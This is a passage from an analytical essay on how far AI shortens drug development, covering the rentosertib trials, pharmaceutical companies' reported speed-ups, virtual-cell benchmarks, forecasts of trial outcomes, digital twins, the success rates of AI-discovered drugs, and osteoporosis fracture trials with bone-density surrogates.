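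Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that kills over several years. Lung capacity is a surrogate endpoint, so a gain in it doesn't show that patients will live longer. All the patients were in China, although the company argues that they resemble patients elsewhere.

The safety results were mixed. The outside report by AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the figures for each group:

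| Group | Patients | Any side effect or other adverse event | Patients with a serious event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

Overall rates of adverse events were similar across the groups, as Insilico emphasises, but seven of the 18 patients on the most promising dose had a serious event, compared with three of 17 on placebo. With so few patients, this difference could be due to chance. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common adverse events that led patients to stop treatment. The researchers called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive", although measures of coughing improved at the highest dose.

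### The Phase 3 trial

In Phase 3, Insilico plans to give 320 patients either rentosertib once a day or a placebo for 52 weeks. As before, patients will be assigned at random, and neither they nor their doctors will know which they are getting. Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial will run at 47 centres in China and that its main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over a year. The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and to have first results in December 2029. It hopes to file for approval in March 2030 and to receive it that September.

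Each patient takes the drug for one year, but Insilico expects enrolment to take about 26 months. That means enrolling roughly 12 patients a month, or one per centre every four months. Centres in Phase 2a recruited faster on average, enrolling all 71 patients within nine months. At their pace, 47 centres would need about 19 months, and the results would come seven months sooner.

The trial may still be too small. Boehringer Ingelheim tested another IPF drug, nerandomilast, in 1,177 patients, also over 52 weeks, and showed that it slowed the decline in lung function (AJMC, 2025). If rentosertib's effect is close to what the Phase 2a trial suggested, 320 patients should be plenty. If it adds only a little to the effect of standard drugs, 320 may be too few.

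Insilico also took a risk to save time. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company went straight to Phase 3 in China without Phase 2b, the larger trial in which developers usually choose a dose. Only 18 patients took the most promising dose for 12 weeks in the earlier Chinese trial. If that dose is wrong, the company will probably find out in 2029, at a much higher cost.

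Approval in China would not make the drug available everywhere. Insilico has also been running a Phase 2a trial in the United States, planned for 60 patients according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Citeline mentions a separate American trial that would combine Phases 2b and 3.

If rentosertib is the first drug with an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule to enter Phase 3, no drug of that kind can have been approved yet. Under a looser definition, whether any AI-designed drug has been approved depends on how much AI must contribute for a drug to count. Moderna and Merck, for example, have a cancer treatment in Phase 3 for which AI chooses each patient's tumour targets. In September 2026, Primack and Rychlewski wrote in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that "precious few" medicines from AI-focused companies had moved beyond Phase 2.

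### What large drug companies report

Large drug companies report savings at the same early stage. According to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, the companies' top scientists said in November 2026 that AI had cut the time to produce new molecules and bring them into trials by up to half. Novartis used to take three years on average to go from the start of a project to a candidate and now takes 18 to 24 months. Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI's 'measurable impact'* reports that AstraZeneca has halved the time it takes to identify promising molecular structures. Bristol Myers Squibb aims to halve the time it takes to choose targets and design molecules.

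Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, gave the most detailed figures. It used to need about eight design-make-test cycles of eight weeks each and now needs three cycles of four weeks, which cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12. It needs fewer cycles because better predictions leave chemists with fewer bad molecules to make. Shortening each cycle also requires faster chemistry and testing, so part of the gain is physical. But the 52 weeks saved are 7 to 10% of the 10 to 15 years that the industry lobby group PhRMA gives for bringing a drug to market.

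These numbers come from the companies themselves, which hope to impress investors, among others. Matt Truppo, Sanofi's head of computational research, was more cautious, expecting AI to cut early discovery time by 20 to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five. The savings may also be hard to repeat in diseases where a company has less data of its own.

Sanofi's other example is more relevant to the bottleneck claim because it concerns trials in people. The company says it saved at least a year on lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, by using AI to turn early biological data into decisions about the clinical programme, which let it skip a dose-selection study. If other companies can do this safely, AI would shorten the part of drug development that takes the most time, but one example can't show how often it would work. Insilico skipped a similar step in China based on a small trial,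 and nobody will know for years whether that was wise.

AI is also speeding up some of the administrative work in trials. Novartis used it to choose sites for a 14,000-person trial of its cholesterol drug Leqvio in a two-hour meeting, instead of the usual four to six weeks (Fick and Erman, 2026, *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions*). The company also enrolled only 13 more patients than its target. A spokesperson said such savings could add up to months over a whole programme. GSK wants to make all its trials 15% faster with a mix of digital and AI tools.

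Shortening rentosertib's Phase 3 by 15% would save about six months. That would be useful to patients who may have only a few years to live, but it would shorten the whole path by less than 5%.

### More candidates and the queue for trials

If AI makes drug candidates cheaper but companies can't test more of them, the extra candidates will have to wait. Suppose companies have the money and hospital sites to start 20 Phase 2 trials a year in some disease, and AI doubles the number of candidates arriving each year from 20 to 40. After five years, 100 candidates are waiting. A new one would then wait five years, far longer than the year or two that AI saved in discovering it. In practice companies would abandon many of the candidates, partly because a patent keeps running while a drug waits.

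Some investors think this describes the industry's problem well. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that the largest costs are in Phases 2 and 3. He fears that AI will help with the easy parts, such as statistics and writing documents for regulators, but not with the hard parts, which are opening hundreds of sites, negotiating with them, and enrolling and monitoring patients. The Novartis example partly addresses his concern, because choosing sites well is one of the harder parts.

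In March 2026, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical testing at 69 companies, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most of the candidates were still at an early stage. An increase of roughly 10% is modest for an industry that claims to have halved its discovery time. This may be because candidates are waiting for trials, or because the faster projects are too recent to have reached them.

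Insilico's pipeline follows the same pattern. It has nominated 31 candidates, 13 of which are cleared for human trials, and has eight Phase 1 trials under way. Some of the other 18 may be recent, and the company may have dropped or sold some, so they shouldn't all be counted as waiting.

Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count, expects the number of AI-enabled drugs entering trials to rise sharply over the next one to three years. He doesn't expect regulators to approve them any sooner, because human trials and regulation are bottlenecks, and he doesn't know whether they will succeed more often than other drugs. If the rise comes and approvals don't follow in the 2030s, that would be much better evidence of a bottleneck in trials and regulation than today's figures.

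The companies respond that they can use AI to choose better candidates and so test fewer weak ones. Bristol Myers Squibb says it wants "only the most differentiated molecules" to advance to late trials, and it runs simulations based on its trial data to decide which ones should. AstraZeneca uses software that analyses images of tumour samples to identify the patients most likely to respond, and has applied it in a Phase 3 lung cancer trial. A trial that enrols only likely responders should show a larger average effect, so it could be smaller. But finding those patients means screening more people, so the approach may save little on recruitment.

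A longer list of candidates is valuable to a company that can tell which ones will work. Picking the best 20 of 40 will produce more approvals from the same number of trials, but if the company's ranking is no better than chance, the extra 20 add almost nothing. The evidence so far is discouraging. IQVIA's Phase 2 figures show no advantage for AI-enabled drugs, and Primack and Rychlewski describe a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The review found that AI has become good at identifying candidates but that there is little proof its predictions hold up in the complexity of human biology. Primack and Rychlewski attribute this partly to the cell data the models learn from, which are too sparse or too messy.

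## Virtual cells and virtual trials: simulation in place of experiments

Drug developers hope to replace some laboratory experiments with virtual cells, which are computer models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or to a change in its genes. Trial forecasts estimate whether a drug will pass a trial before the trial starts, so companies could cancel trials that are likely to fail. Digital twins predict how each patient in a trial would do without the drug, so fewer patients would need to take a placebo.

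Trial forecasts and digital twins target the clinical stage, which takes up most of a drug's development time. McKinsey put investment in AI drug discovery at $8.4 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2023 figure, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Most of that money goes to designing molecules, because the technology works best there, and less goes to showing that the molecules help patients.

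### Virtual cells

To train a virtual cell, researchers need perturbation experiments, in which they switch off a gene or add a chemical and measure the activity of thousands of genes. The model learns from many such experiments and predicts the results of new ones. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs, far more than any laboratory could test.

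Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested how well models predict gene activity after a change to one or two genes. They compared five foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks) and two other deep-learning models against deliberately simple methods. None of the seven did better than the simple methods.

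*Systema*, a framework for testing such models, shows that simple averages did about as well as three leading models, CPA, GEARS and scGPT, across ten datasets and five cell lines. One baseline averages the gene activity of all the altered cells in the training data and predicts that average for every new gene. For a change to two genes, another baseline averages the results of changing each one alone.

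Predicting the average response can score well because cells react to many kinds of damage in similar ways, such as by growing more slowly. If this shared reaction accounts for four-fifths of the variation in a cell's response, a method that always predicts it would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the true result, even though it uses no information about the gene in question. Such a method is useless for choosing a drug target, because the researcher needs to know how one gene differs from the others.

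Other groups have reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. All three work at Pfizer, which would benefit from a working virtual cell. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers a different task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus from the responses of other groups. The outcome was much the same on four datasets.

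However, the result depends on the choice of score. According to *VCBench* (2026), a set of tests for virtual cells, simple linear methods capture the overall pattern of gene activity but make substantial errors about which genes a change affects, and by how much. Scores that focus on those details can favour deep learning. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that many comparisons found no advantage for foundation models, but several recent ones that used other scores found one. It concludes that "the jury is still out" and advises researchers to pick a score that fits the intended use.

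Newer models have not settled the question. *OCOO-T* (2026) describes a fairly simple model that predicts how cells respond to both chemical and genetic changes. It is trained to turn random noise into a realistic profile of gene activity. Its benchmark scores are competitive, but the paper says that "important gaps remain" between benchmarks and real biological use, and it calls for harder tests on unfamiliar treatments, cell types, laboratories and procedures. A model that works only on data from the laboratory that trained it would not save another laboratory many experiments.

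Even a perfect virtual cell would save little time if it only replaced experiments in dishes, which usually take days or weeks. For rentosertib, getting from the start of the programme to a candidate took only about an eighth of the total time. A virtual cell would be much more valuable if it helped researchers choose targets that matter in patients, because that would reduce failures in Phase 2. The tests so far offer little evidence that it can, since they measure what happens in cells grown in a laboratory, not in a diseased organ.

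### Forecasting a trial before it starts

Novartis expected del-desiran, a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, to reach peak sales of $5 billion a year. When the drug missed its goal in a late-stage trial in September 2026, the company lost $30 billion in market value. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, had predicted in July that the benefit would be insignificant.

The company says it uses DNA sequence data to simulate people who meet a trial's entry criteria, and then gives them a model of the drug. Some AI simulations of trials take a month or less. In July the company also sent Reuters its forecasts for several other prominent trials, before anyone knew the results. By 7 October it had been right about five of six:

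| Drug | Forecast | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (Novartis) | No significant benefit | Yes |
| Melanoma vaccine (Moderna and Merck) | Success | Yes |
| Wainua, heart disease (AstraZeneca and Ionis) | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab, heart disease (Novo Nordisk) | Failure | Yes |
| Pneumococcal vaccine (Vaxcyte) | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen, heart disease (Novartis) | Success | No |

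Sending the forecasts to a news agency in advance was a good test, because the company couldn't adjust them afterwards. But six forecasts are too few to show much. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. If each forecast has the same chance of being right, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 36% to almost 100%. A forecaster who is right three times out of four would need about 30 forecasts to show reliably that they were beating chance.

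The six trials were also not a random sample. BioinvestGPT has made forecasts for a wide range of trials, and the ones it gave Reuters were high-profile cases with a lot of existing public information. Some may have been easy to predict. The fairest comparison would be with specialist investors' forecasts for the same trials.

Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, and the company's model predicted that this would help patients. The trial showed no reduction in major heart attacks and strokes. Bragi Lovetrue, the company's co-founder, said "we got the mechanism wrong" because the model ignored inherited differences in the particle's size. The forecast was wrong about what drug developers most need to know, which is whether changing a marker will help patients.

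BioinvestGPT also predicted that Biogen's litifilimab would fail in two Phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, the most common form of the disease. Biogen (2026) announced in December that both trials had missed their main goals, so BioinvestGPT has now been right about six of seven drugs. The two trials should count as one forecast because they tested the same drug in the same disease. Failure was also a safe prediction. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel, quoted in BioSpace's *Biogen’s lupus bet offers mixed results*, called systemic lupus "historically a very tough indication".

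A forecaster who relies on past results may also be too pessimistic about new ideas. Diana Gallagher, who leads clinical development for immunology at Biogen, made this objection before the results came out, noting that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus. Litifilimab then succeeded in cutaneous lupus, which affects the skin, in the first positive registrational trial (one meant to support an application for approval) for that disease. A model could have learned from litifilimab's two earlier Phase 2 successes in cutaneous lupus, but not from any earlier success in a registrational trial for the disease.

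Chance also affects trial results, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. Researchers typically design a trial to have an 80 or 90% chance of detecting a real effect, so some trials of drugs that work will fail. In November 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu met its main goal in one Phase 3 lupus trial, but its result in a second was not statistically significant, and no model of the drug's biology alone could have predicted both results.

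OpenAI and the start-up Babylon Biosciences tested forecasts of trial success on a larger scale. They trained a version of OpenAI's o3-mini on scientific papers and findings from 430 trials, using a grading system written by Babylon's drug developers, according to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen successful trial higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Training raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.84 on studies whose results the model had not been given.

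An AUC of 0.84 would be very useful if it held up in practice. Suppose companies have 100 drugs ready for Phase 2, of which 29 would succeed, and they test only the 50 with the highest scores. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves with the same spread, those 50 would include about 25 of the 29 successes. The success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%, and companies would run half as many trials. At an AUC of 0.65, the 50 drugs tested would include only 19 of the 29 successes.

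The published figure probably overstates what companies would gain at Phase 2. The companies behind it produced the numbers themselves and didn't report accuracy for each stage of development. A model can get a higher AUC by giving higher scores to drugs in late trials, which succeed more often than drugs in early ones. In the example, four drugs that would have worked never reach a trial, so nobody finds out that the model was wrong about them.

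Forecasts also don't shorten the trials of drugs that work, though they can raise throughput by freeing money and patients for better candidates. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, thinks the industry should ask "how to run fewer trials that are going to fail". He expects that within about three years it will be unethical to enrol patients in a trial that will most likely fail, but he agrees that human trials will always be necessary. Andy Plump, head of research at Takeda, doubts that AI is close to making definitive predictions. BioinvestGPT predicts that Takeda's drug zasocitinib will fail in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis.

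### Digital twins

In a clinical trial, a digital twin is a prediction of how one patient would do on a placebo or standard treatment. Researchers train a model on records of earlier patients, then give it the measurements taken when the new patient joins the trial. At the end, they compare the patient's actual outcome with the prediction.

The cautious way to use the predictions is to keep the randomised control group and treat each prediction as one more fact about the patient, like age or severity of disease. This removes some of the differences between patients that would otherwise hide the drug's effect. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, the rule of thumb for the size of a trial becomes

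patients per group ≈ 16(1 − ρ²)/*d*²

With *d* = 0.2 and no predictions, a trial needs 400 patients in each group. With a correlation of 0.5 it needs 300, which makes the trial 25% smaller. Alternatively, researchers could keep 400 patients on the drug and cut the control group to 240. That would appeal to patients who don't want a placebo, but the trial would be only 20% smaller.

Trials often already adjust for patients' starting measurements, so part of this gain is not new. If ordinary adjustment gives a correlation of 0.4 and a digital twin raises it to 0.5, the trial needs only about 11% fewer patients. IQVIA put enrolment time at 16.3 months in 2025, so at the same monthly pace an 11% smaller trial would save less than two months, and patients would still have to take the drug for as long as before.

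A bolder approach is to replace some or all of the control patients with their predicted outcomes. The trial would need even fewer patients, but any error in the model would directly bias the estimate of the drug's effect. Biogen reported that placebo patients did better in the two Phase 3 lupus trials than in its earlier Phase 2 trial. If the company had used the Phase 2 placebo results to predict the control group's outcomes, it would have underestimated how well those patients did, and the drug would have looked more effective than it was. With a real control group, a poor model only makes the reduction in trial size smaller.

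Regulators have been more open to the cautious approach. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion on one such method, from the company Unlearn, for Phase 2 and 3 trials that measure a continuous outcome, such as a memory test score. In April 2026 the FDA announced a pilot programme to study how AI could improve early-phase trials, according to Swissinfo's *AI’s next pharma challenge*. The two agencies have also published ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, and the FDA has reported more than 1,500 submissions involving AI, according to PYMNTS. Those submissions involve many kinds of AI, so the total doesn't show how often regulators accept simulated patients as evidence.

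### How often AI-designed drugs succeed

If AI already produced much better drugs, they should succeed more often in trials. The first widely cited comparison was a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. According to ProMarket, 80 to 90% passed Phase 1, compared with a historical norm of about half. About 40% passed Phase 2. Jayanth saw reason to expect improvement in Phases 2 and 3 in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary on the consultancy's website.

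More recent figures are mixed. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a December 2025 report by the data company PitchBook that also put the Phase 2 success rate at 40%, against an industry average of 29%, but AI-focused companies had completed only 10 trials. In 2026, PYMNTS reported that 45% of drugs from "AI-native" biotechnology companies advanced from Phase 2, against 29% across the industry, and warned that the clinical data were limited. IQVIA's comparison, in Roland's article, showed no difference in Phase 2.

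| Figures from | Phase 1: AI | Phase 1: comparison | Phase 2: AI | Phase 2: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, 2024 | 80–90% | About 50% | About 40% | See below |
| PitchBook, 2025 | Not compared here | 40–65% | 40% | 29% |
| IQVIA, 2026 | 75% | Substantially lower | Same as peers | Same as AI group |
| PYMNTS, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 45% | 29% |

The apparent gain from AI in the Boston Consulting Group's 40% depends partly on which average it is compared with, because different averages cover different years and diseases. The figure is higher than 29%, but IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey of the field, describes it as comparable to historic averages.

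The small number of drugs is the bigger problem. IntuitionLabs reports that only eight of the 117 AI-enabled drugs counted in mid-2025 had completed Phase 2. The 45% success rate must come from a different set, since no whole number of successes out of eight gives that rate. Five out of 11 would, but the 95% confidence interval would then run from about 17% to 77%, which includes the industry average. Researchers would need Phase 2 results for about 67 drugs to reliably distinguish a true rate of 45% from 29%.

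Selection could also explain part of the gap. Most of IQVIA's AI-enabled programmes aimed at known targets, and such programmes should do better in Phase 2 whoever designs the molecule. Small AI companies may also choose different diseases from the industry as a whole. IQVIA partly addressed this by comparing AI-enabled programmes with others at companies of similar size, and the Phase 2 advantage disappeared. I would therefore give that result more weight than the 45%, although IQVIA's sample is also small.

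"Advanced" is also a weaker standard than "worked". A company decides for itself whether to move a drug to the next phase, and a small company with few products has strong reasons to continue. Rentosertib, for example, went on to Phase 3 after 18 patients had taken its most promising dose. By contrast, IntuitionLabs reports that Recursion dropped REC-994 despite an early positive sign in Phase 2. Whether REC-994 counts as a success or a failure would noticeably change a rate based on about ten drugs.

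The evidence for Phase 1 is better because several groups found a large gain. PitchBook suggested that better choice of targets may explain it, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, since Phase 1 trials often enrol healthy volunteers.

### What a higher success rate would save

Suppose the 45% is right. About half of drugs pass Phase 1 and 57.8% pass Phase 3, by the averages that ProMarket and Teslo cite. If every drug that passes Phase 3 wins approval, the number of drugs that must enter each phase for one approval is:

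| | Phase 2 success of 29% | Phase 2 success of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Drugs entering Phase 2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Drugs entering Phase 1 | 11.9 | 7.7 |

Dividing 1.7 by the Phase 2 success rate gives the number of Phase 2 programmes per approved drug, and dividing that by a half gives the number of Phase 1 programmes. The improvement would save about two Phase 2 programmes and four Phase 1 programmes per approved drug, or about a third of all programmes. It would save no Phase 3 programmes, because the drugs that reach Phase 3 would fail there as often as before. Much of the money also goes to Phase 3. In Alzheimer's disease, private companies spent $42.5 billion on trials between 1995 and 2021, 57% of it on Phase 3, according to Swissinfo.

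If companies instead started as many drugs as they do now, approvals would rise by 55%, but so would the number of Phase 3 trials to fund and fill with patients. If the Phase 1 success rate also rose from 50% to 75%, approvals would be about 2.3 times today's level. This is roughly consistent with the forecast in PitchBook's *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne et al., 2025) that AI may double historical success rates. Even a doubling would be far short of a tenfold rise, and each successful drug would still spend as many years in trials as it does now.

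### Trials as a source of data

Teslo objects to relying on better predictions because trials serve two purposes. Large, late trials mainly test whether a drug works under set conditions, while small, early trials are mainly for learning how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. AI models need human data to improve, so Teslo describes a feedback loop between models and trials that runs only as fast as the trials do.

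BioinvestGPT found the flaw in its model because Novartis ran the pelacarsen trial. Nobody could have checked a forecast of failure if Novartis had believed it and cancelled a similar trial. If companies only test drugs with good forecasts, they will collect little data on the others, and some of the models' mistakes will go uncorrected. Companies could reduce this problem by running a few small trials of drugs with poor forecasts, although patients and investors might understandably object.

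Hospitals already hold a great deal of data on people. Owkin, an AI company in Paris, draws on records and samples from patients in ordinary care at more than 800 hospitals. Jonas Béal, its head of product, said in R&D World's *Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved* that most researchers start with laboratory models "just because it's easier". Owkin starts with patient data instead, and aims for more than half of the drugs that enter trials to succeed.

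Hospital data can show which patients get worse and what is different about their tumours or genes. They are less useful for predicting the effect of blocking a protein that no existing drug blocks. Human genetics can help, because some people are born with a variant that weakens the protein, and researchers can see whether they get the disease less often. Takeda found the target of zasocitinib this way. But genetic evidence isn't enough by itself. Studies had linked inherited high lipoprotein(a) to heart disease, yet pelacarsen, which lowers it, still failed. Lowering a risk factor late in life may not undo decades of exposure to it.

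Béal says that finding ideas is now fairly easy and cheap, but validating them can be expensive and slow. Owkin therefore wants its AI to design experiments to test these ideas and to learn from the results.

A second reply is that researchers can learn from many trials at once. Phase 2 takes about 3.6 years, so a model that learns only from completed Phase 2 trials gets fewer than three rounds of feedback in a decade. But each round could include hundreds of drugs, and researchers can take blood and tissue samples before a trial ends. Teslo's own proposal, to start more small early trials and to start them sooner, would also give models more human data in less time, though the drugs they help to design would still need late trials.

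## Osteoporosis drugs: good candidates, slow trials

Osteoporosis researchers have long had a good way to predict, before a trial, whether a drug will work in people, which is close to what AI companies promise for other diseases. Osteoporosis weakens bones until they break easily, mostly in women after menopause. It affects more than 10 million Americans, and people who break a hip have a 25% chance of dying within a year, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study Teslo wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

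Researchers make the prediction with rats. When they remove a rat's ovaries, its oestrogen falls and it loses bone much as women do after menopause. The FDA's 1994 guidelines describe this as an excellent model of the disease, according to the practical guide *Ovariectomized rat model of osteoporosis*. The model is imperfect because rats lack the well-developed system that people have for renewing dense bone, according to *A Comparison of Osteoblast and Osteoclast In Vitro Co-Culture Models*.

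Teslo credits the rat model for the unusually high success rate of osteoporosis drugs in Phase 3 trials, 83.7% against 57.8% across all diseases. Pharmaceutical Technology cites GlobalData figures of 83% for postmenopausal osteoporosis but 67% for osteoporosis as a whole, so the advantage over the all-disease rate could be about 25 percentage points or only about 9.

The success rate is less impressive when counted from Phase 1. Fewer than 15% of the osteoporosis drugs that entered Phase 1 between 1990 and 2020 won approval, according to *Novel bioactive compounds in the treatment of osteoporosis*, a 2026 review. That is at most about twice the 6.7% that Citeline found for all diseases in more recent years. Several classes of drug failed, some because of side effects and others because they had too little effect on human bone.

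Few companies take osteoporosis drugs to Phase 3, although those that do have better odds than most. Teslo blames the trials, which she says typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Her enrolment range seems to fit whole programmes better than single trials. Amgen and UCB tested romosozumab, the newest approved osteoporosis drug, in one trial of about 6,000 patients and another of about 4,000, according to Pink Sheet. Fracture trials last two to five years, according to the FDA (2025).

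Teslo counts only two drug candidates left in late-stage development, and even that count is high. One, AGA2118, is still in a Phase 2 trial of 379 women, with results due in 2027, according to its developer, Angitia Biopharmaceuticals (2026). The other, Entera Bio's EB613, is a tablet version of teriparatide, a bone-building drug that patients have injected for over 20 years. Other products are in Phase 3, but they include copies of existing medicines, such as Samsung Bioepis's version of denosumab.

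### Why researchers have to wait for fractures

Most women who join an osteoporosis trial won't break a hip during it, whether or not they take the drug. To tell whether the drug prevents fractures, researchers have to compare how many women in each group have one, so they have to wait until enough fractures have occurred.

The number they need depends on the hazard ratio (HR), the fracture rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group. A drug that cuts the risk by 40% has a hazard ratio of 0.6. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is

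fractures needed = 4(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (ln HR)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect.

The formula follows from the random error in counting fractures. If *D* fractures fall about evenly between the two groups, the estimated ln HR has a variance of roughly 2/*D* + 2/*D*, or 4/*D*. To detect the effect reliably, the true ln HR must lie *z*₁ + *z*₂ standard errors from zero. Solving for *D* gives the formula.

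Suppose a trial enrols 10,000 women, half of them on a placebo, and 0.5% of untreated women break a hip each year. The placebo group then has 25 hip fractures a year, and the treated group has fewer, depending on the drug.

| Cut in hip fractures | Fractures needed | Fractures per year in the trial | Years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 45 | 19 |
| 40% | 161 | 40 | 4 |
| 50% | 87 | 37.5 | 2.3 |
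| 70% | 29 | 32.5 | 0.9 |

As with the 16/*d*² rule, the developer's confidence in the drug doesn't enter the calculation, so Teslo is right that a higher success rate doesn't by itself shorten a trial. Confidence would save time only if regulators accepted weaker proof. If they allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm for the drug that cuts fractures by 40%, the company would need 131 fractures instead of 161 and would finish about nine months sooner.

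A larger effect saves much more time. A drug that cuts fractures by 70% rather than 40% needs less than a fifth as many, and the trial takes under a year instead of four. This is Amodei's strongest point, and with a good enough drug it would even make his one-year trial possible. In this example the drug would have to prevent about two-thirds of hip fractures. (The approximation is rough when the count is as low as 29, so a real trial would probably aim for more.)

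Companies can also shorten the wait by enrolling more people. The 161 fractures require about 40,000 patient-years of follow-up, which a trial could reach in one year with 40,000 women. But companies already find trials of 10,000 hard to pay for. Dennis Black, who helped lead the effort to change the endpoint, said that developing new osteoporosis drugs had become "just not feasible" for companies, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*.

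### Where a large effect stops helping

The example compares the drug with a placebo, which becomes harder to justify once good treatments exist. In 2008 Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard professor of orthopaedic surgery, noted that partly effective drugs were raising the bar for new ones. If the placebo group instead took an existing drug that cuts hip fractures by 40%, a new drug that cuts them by 70% would only halve the remaining rate. Researchers would need 87 fractures to detect that difference, but the two groups together would have only 22.5 a year, so testing the same drug would take almost four years instead of less than one.

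The benefit may also come late, because a drug that rebuilds bone can't be expected to prevent fractures immediately. If a drug did nothing for a year and then cut hip fractures by 70%, a trial with a placebo group would need roughly three years. About 50 women, split evenly between the groups, would break a hip in the first year, and those fractures would make the later difference harder to detect.

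Detecting rare side effects takes more patients than showing a drug's benefit. In the second large trial of romosozumab, 2.5% of the women taking it had serious heart problems, against 1.9% of those taking an older drug, according to The Rheumatologist. The first large trial had shown no such difference. Researchers would need about 9,400 people per group to detect a gap that size with 80% power. The trial had roughly 2,000 per group, so chance could explain the gap, but the drug still carries a warning about heart risks.

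Merck lost far more with odanacatib. Its 12-year programme enrolled more than 16,000 women, and the drug met its effectiveness goals, but Merck abandoned it because a later safety analysis found a higher risk of stroke. IFP puts the cost at about $1.6 billion in today's money. If the drug had prevented fractures so well that the trial could stop after 29 of them, fewer women would have taken it, for less time, and the higher stroke risk would have been easier to miss.

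Regulators may also require a minimum period of follow-up, however large the effect. Pink Sheet reports that both romosozumab trials were to collect 24 months of fracture data, as the FDA wanted. The trials began in 2012, and the drug received approval in 2019.

Prevention is even harder to test because healthier people have fewer fractures. If only 0.05% of untreated people broke a hip each year, a tenth of the rate in the example, a trial with 10,000 people would take 40 years for a drug that cut the risk by 40%, and about nine years for one that cut it by 70%. Teslo regards ageing as the extreme case, because researchers would have to follow many people for decades to show that a drug lengthened life or kept them healthy for longer.

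She expects money to go to diseases with quick results instead. A 2015 study she cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, so the shorter trials may not explain the whole gap in investment. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%.

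### Bone density in place of fractures

In osteoporosis the obvious surrogate is bone mineral density, which doctors have routinely measured with low-dose X-ray scans since the 1980s. Researchers can learn much more from each patient this way, because every woman in a trial has a bone density to measure, whereas fewer than 2% of the women in the four-year example have a hip fracture.

In 2013 Bouxsein and an international group of academics founded SABRE, a project to persuade the FDA to accept bone density as a surrogate. Nearly every osteoporosis trial already measured density, so they didn't need to discover anything or run a new trial. But the records belonged to many companies and research groups, and some had changed hands in mergers. Finding them and negotiating legal terms for each took most of the first five years. The group had about $2 million in total, some of it from the National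 Dairy Council, and its members worked on the project alongside their teaching and research. Black told IFP that more staff to handle the data would have sped up the project.

SABRE eventually covered 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. For each trial, the researchers calculated how much more bone density the treated group gained than the control group, and how much the treatment reduced fractures. They measured the relationship between the two across trials using *R*², the share of the variation in fracture reduction that density gains account for. For both spine fractures and fractures elsewhere, at least one density measure had an *R*² above 0.65, a common benchmark for a strong surrogate. Diastolic blood pressure, which doctors have long accepted as a surrogate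 for stroke, has an *R*² of 0.58.

The result was weaker for hip fractures, which are rare. The researchers therefore calculated the smallest gain in density that reliably predicts fewer fractures. For hip fractures, it is a 3.18% gain at the hip.

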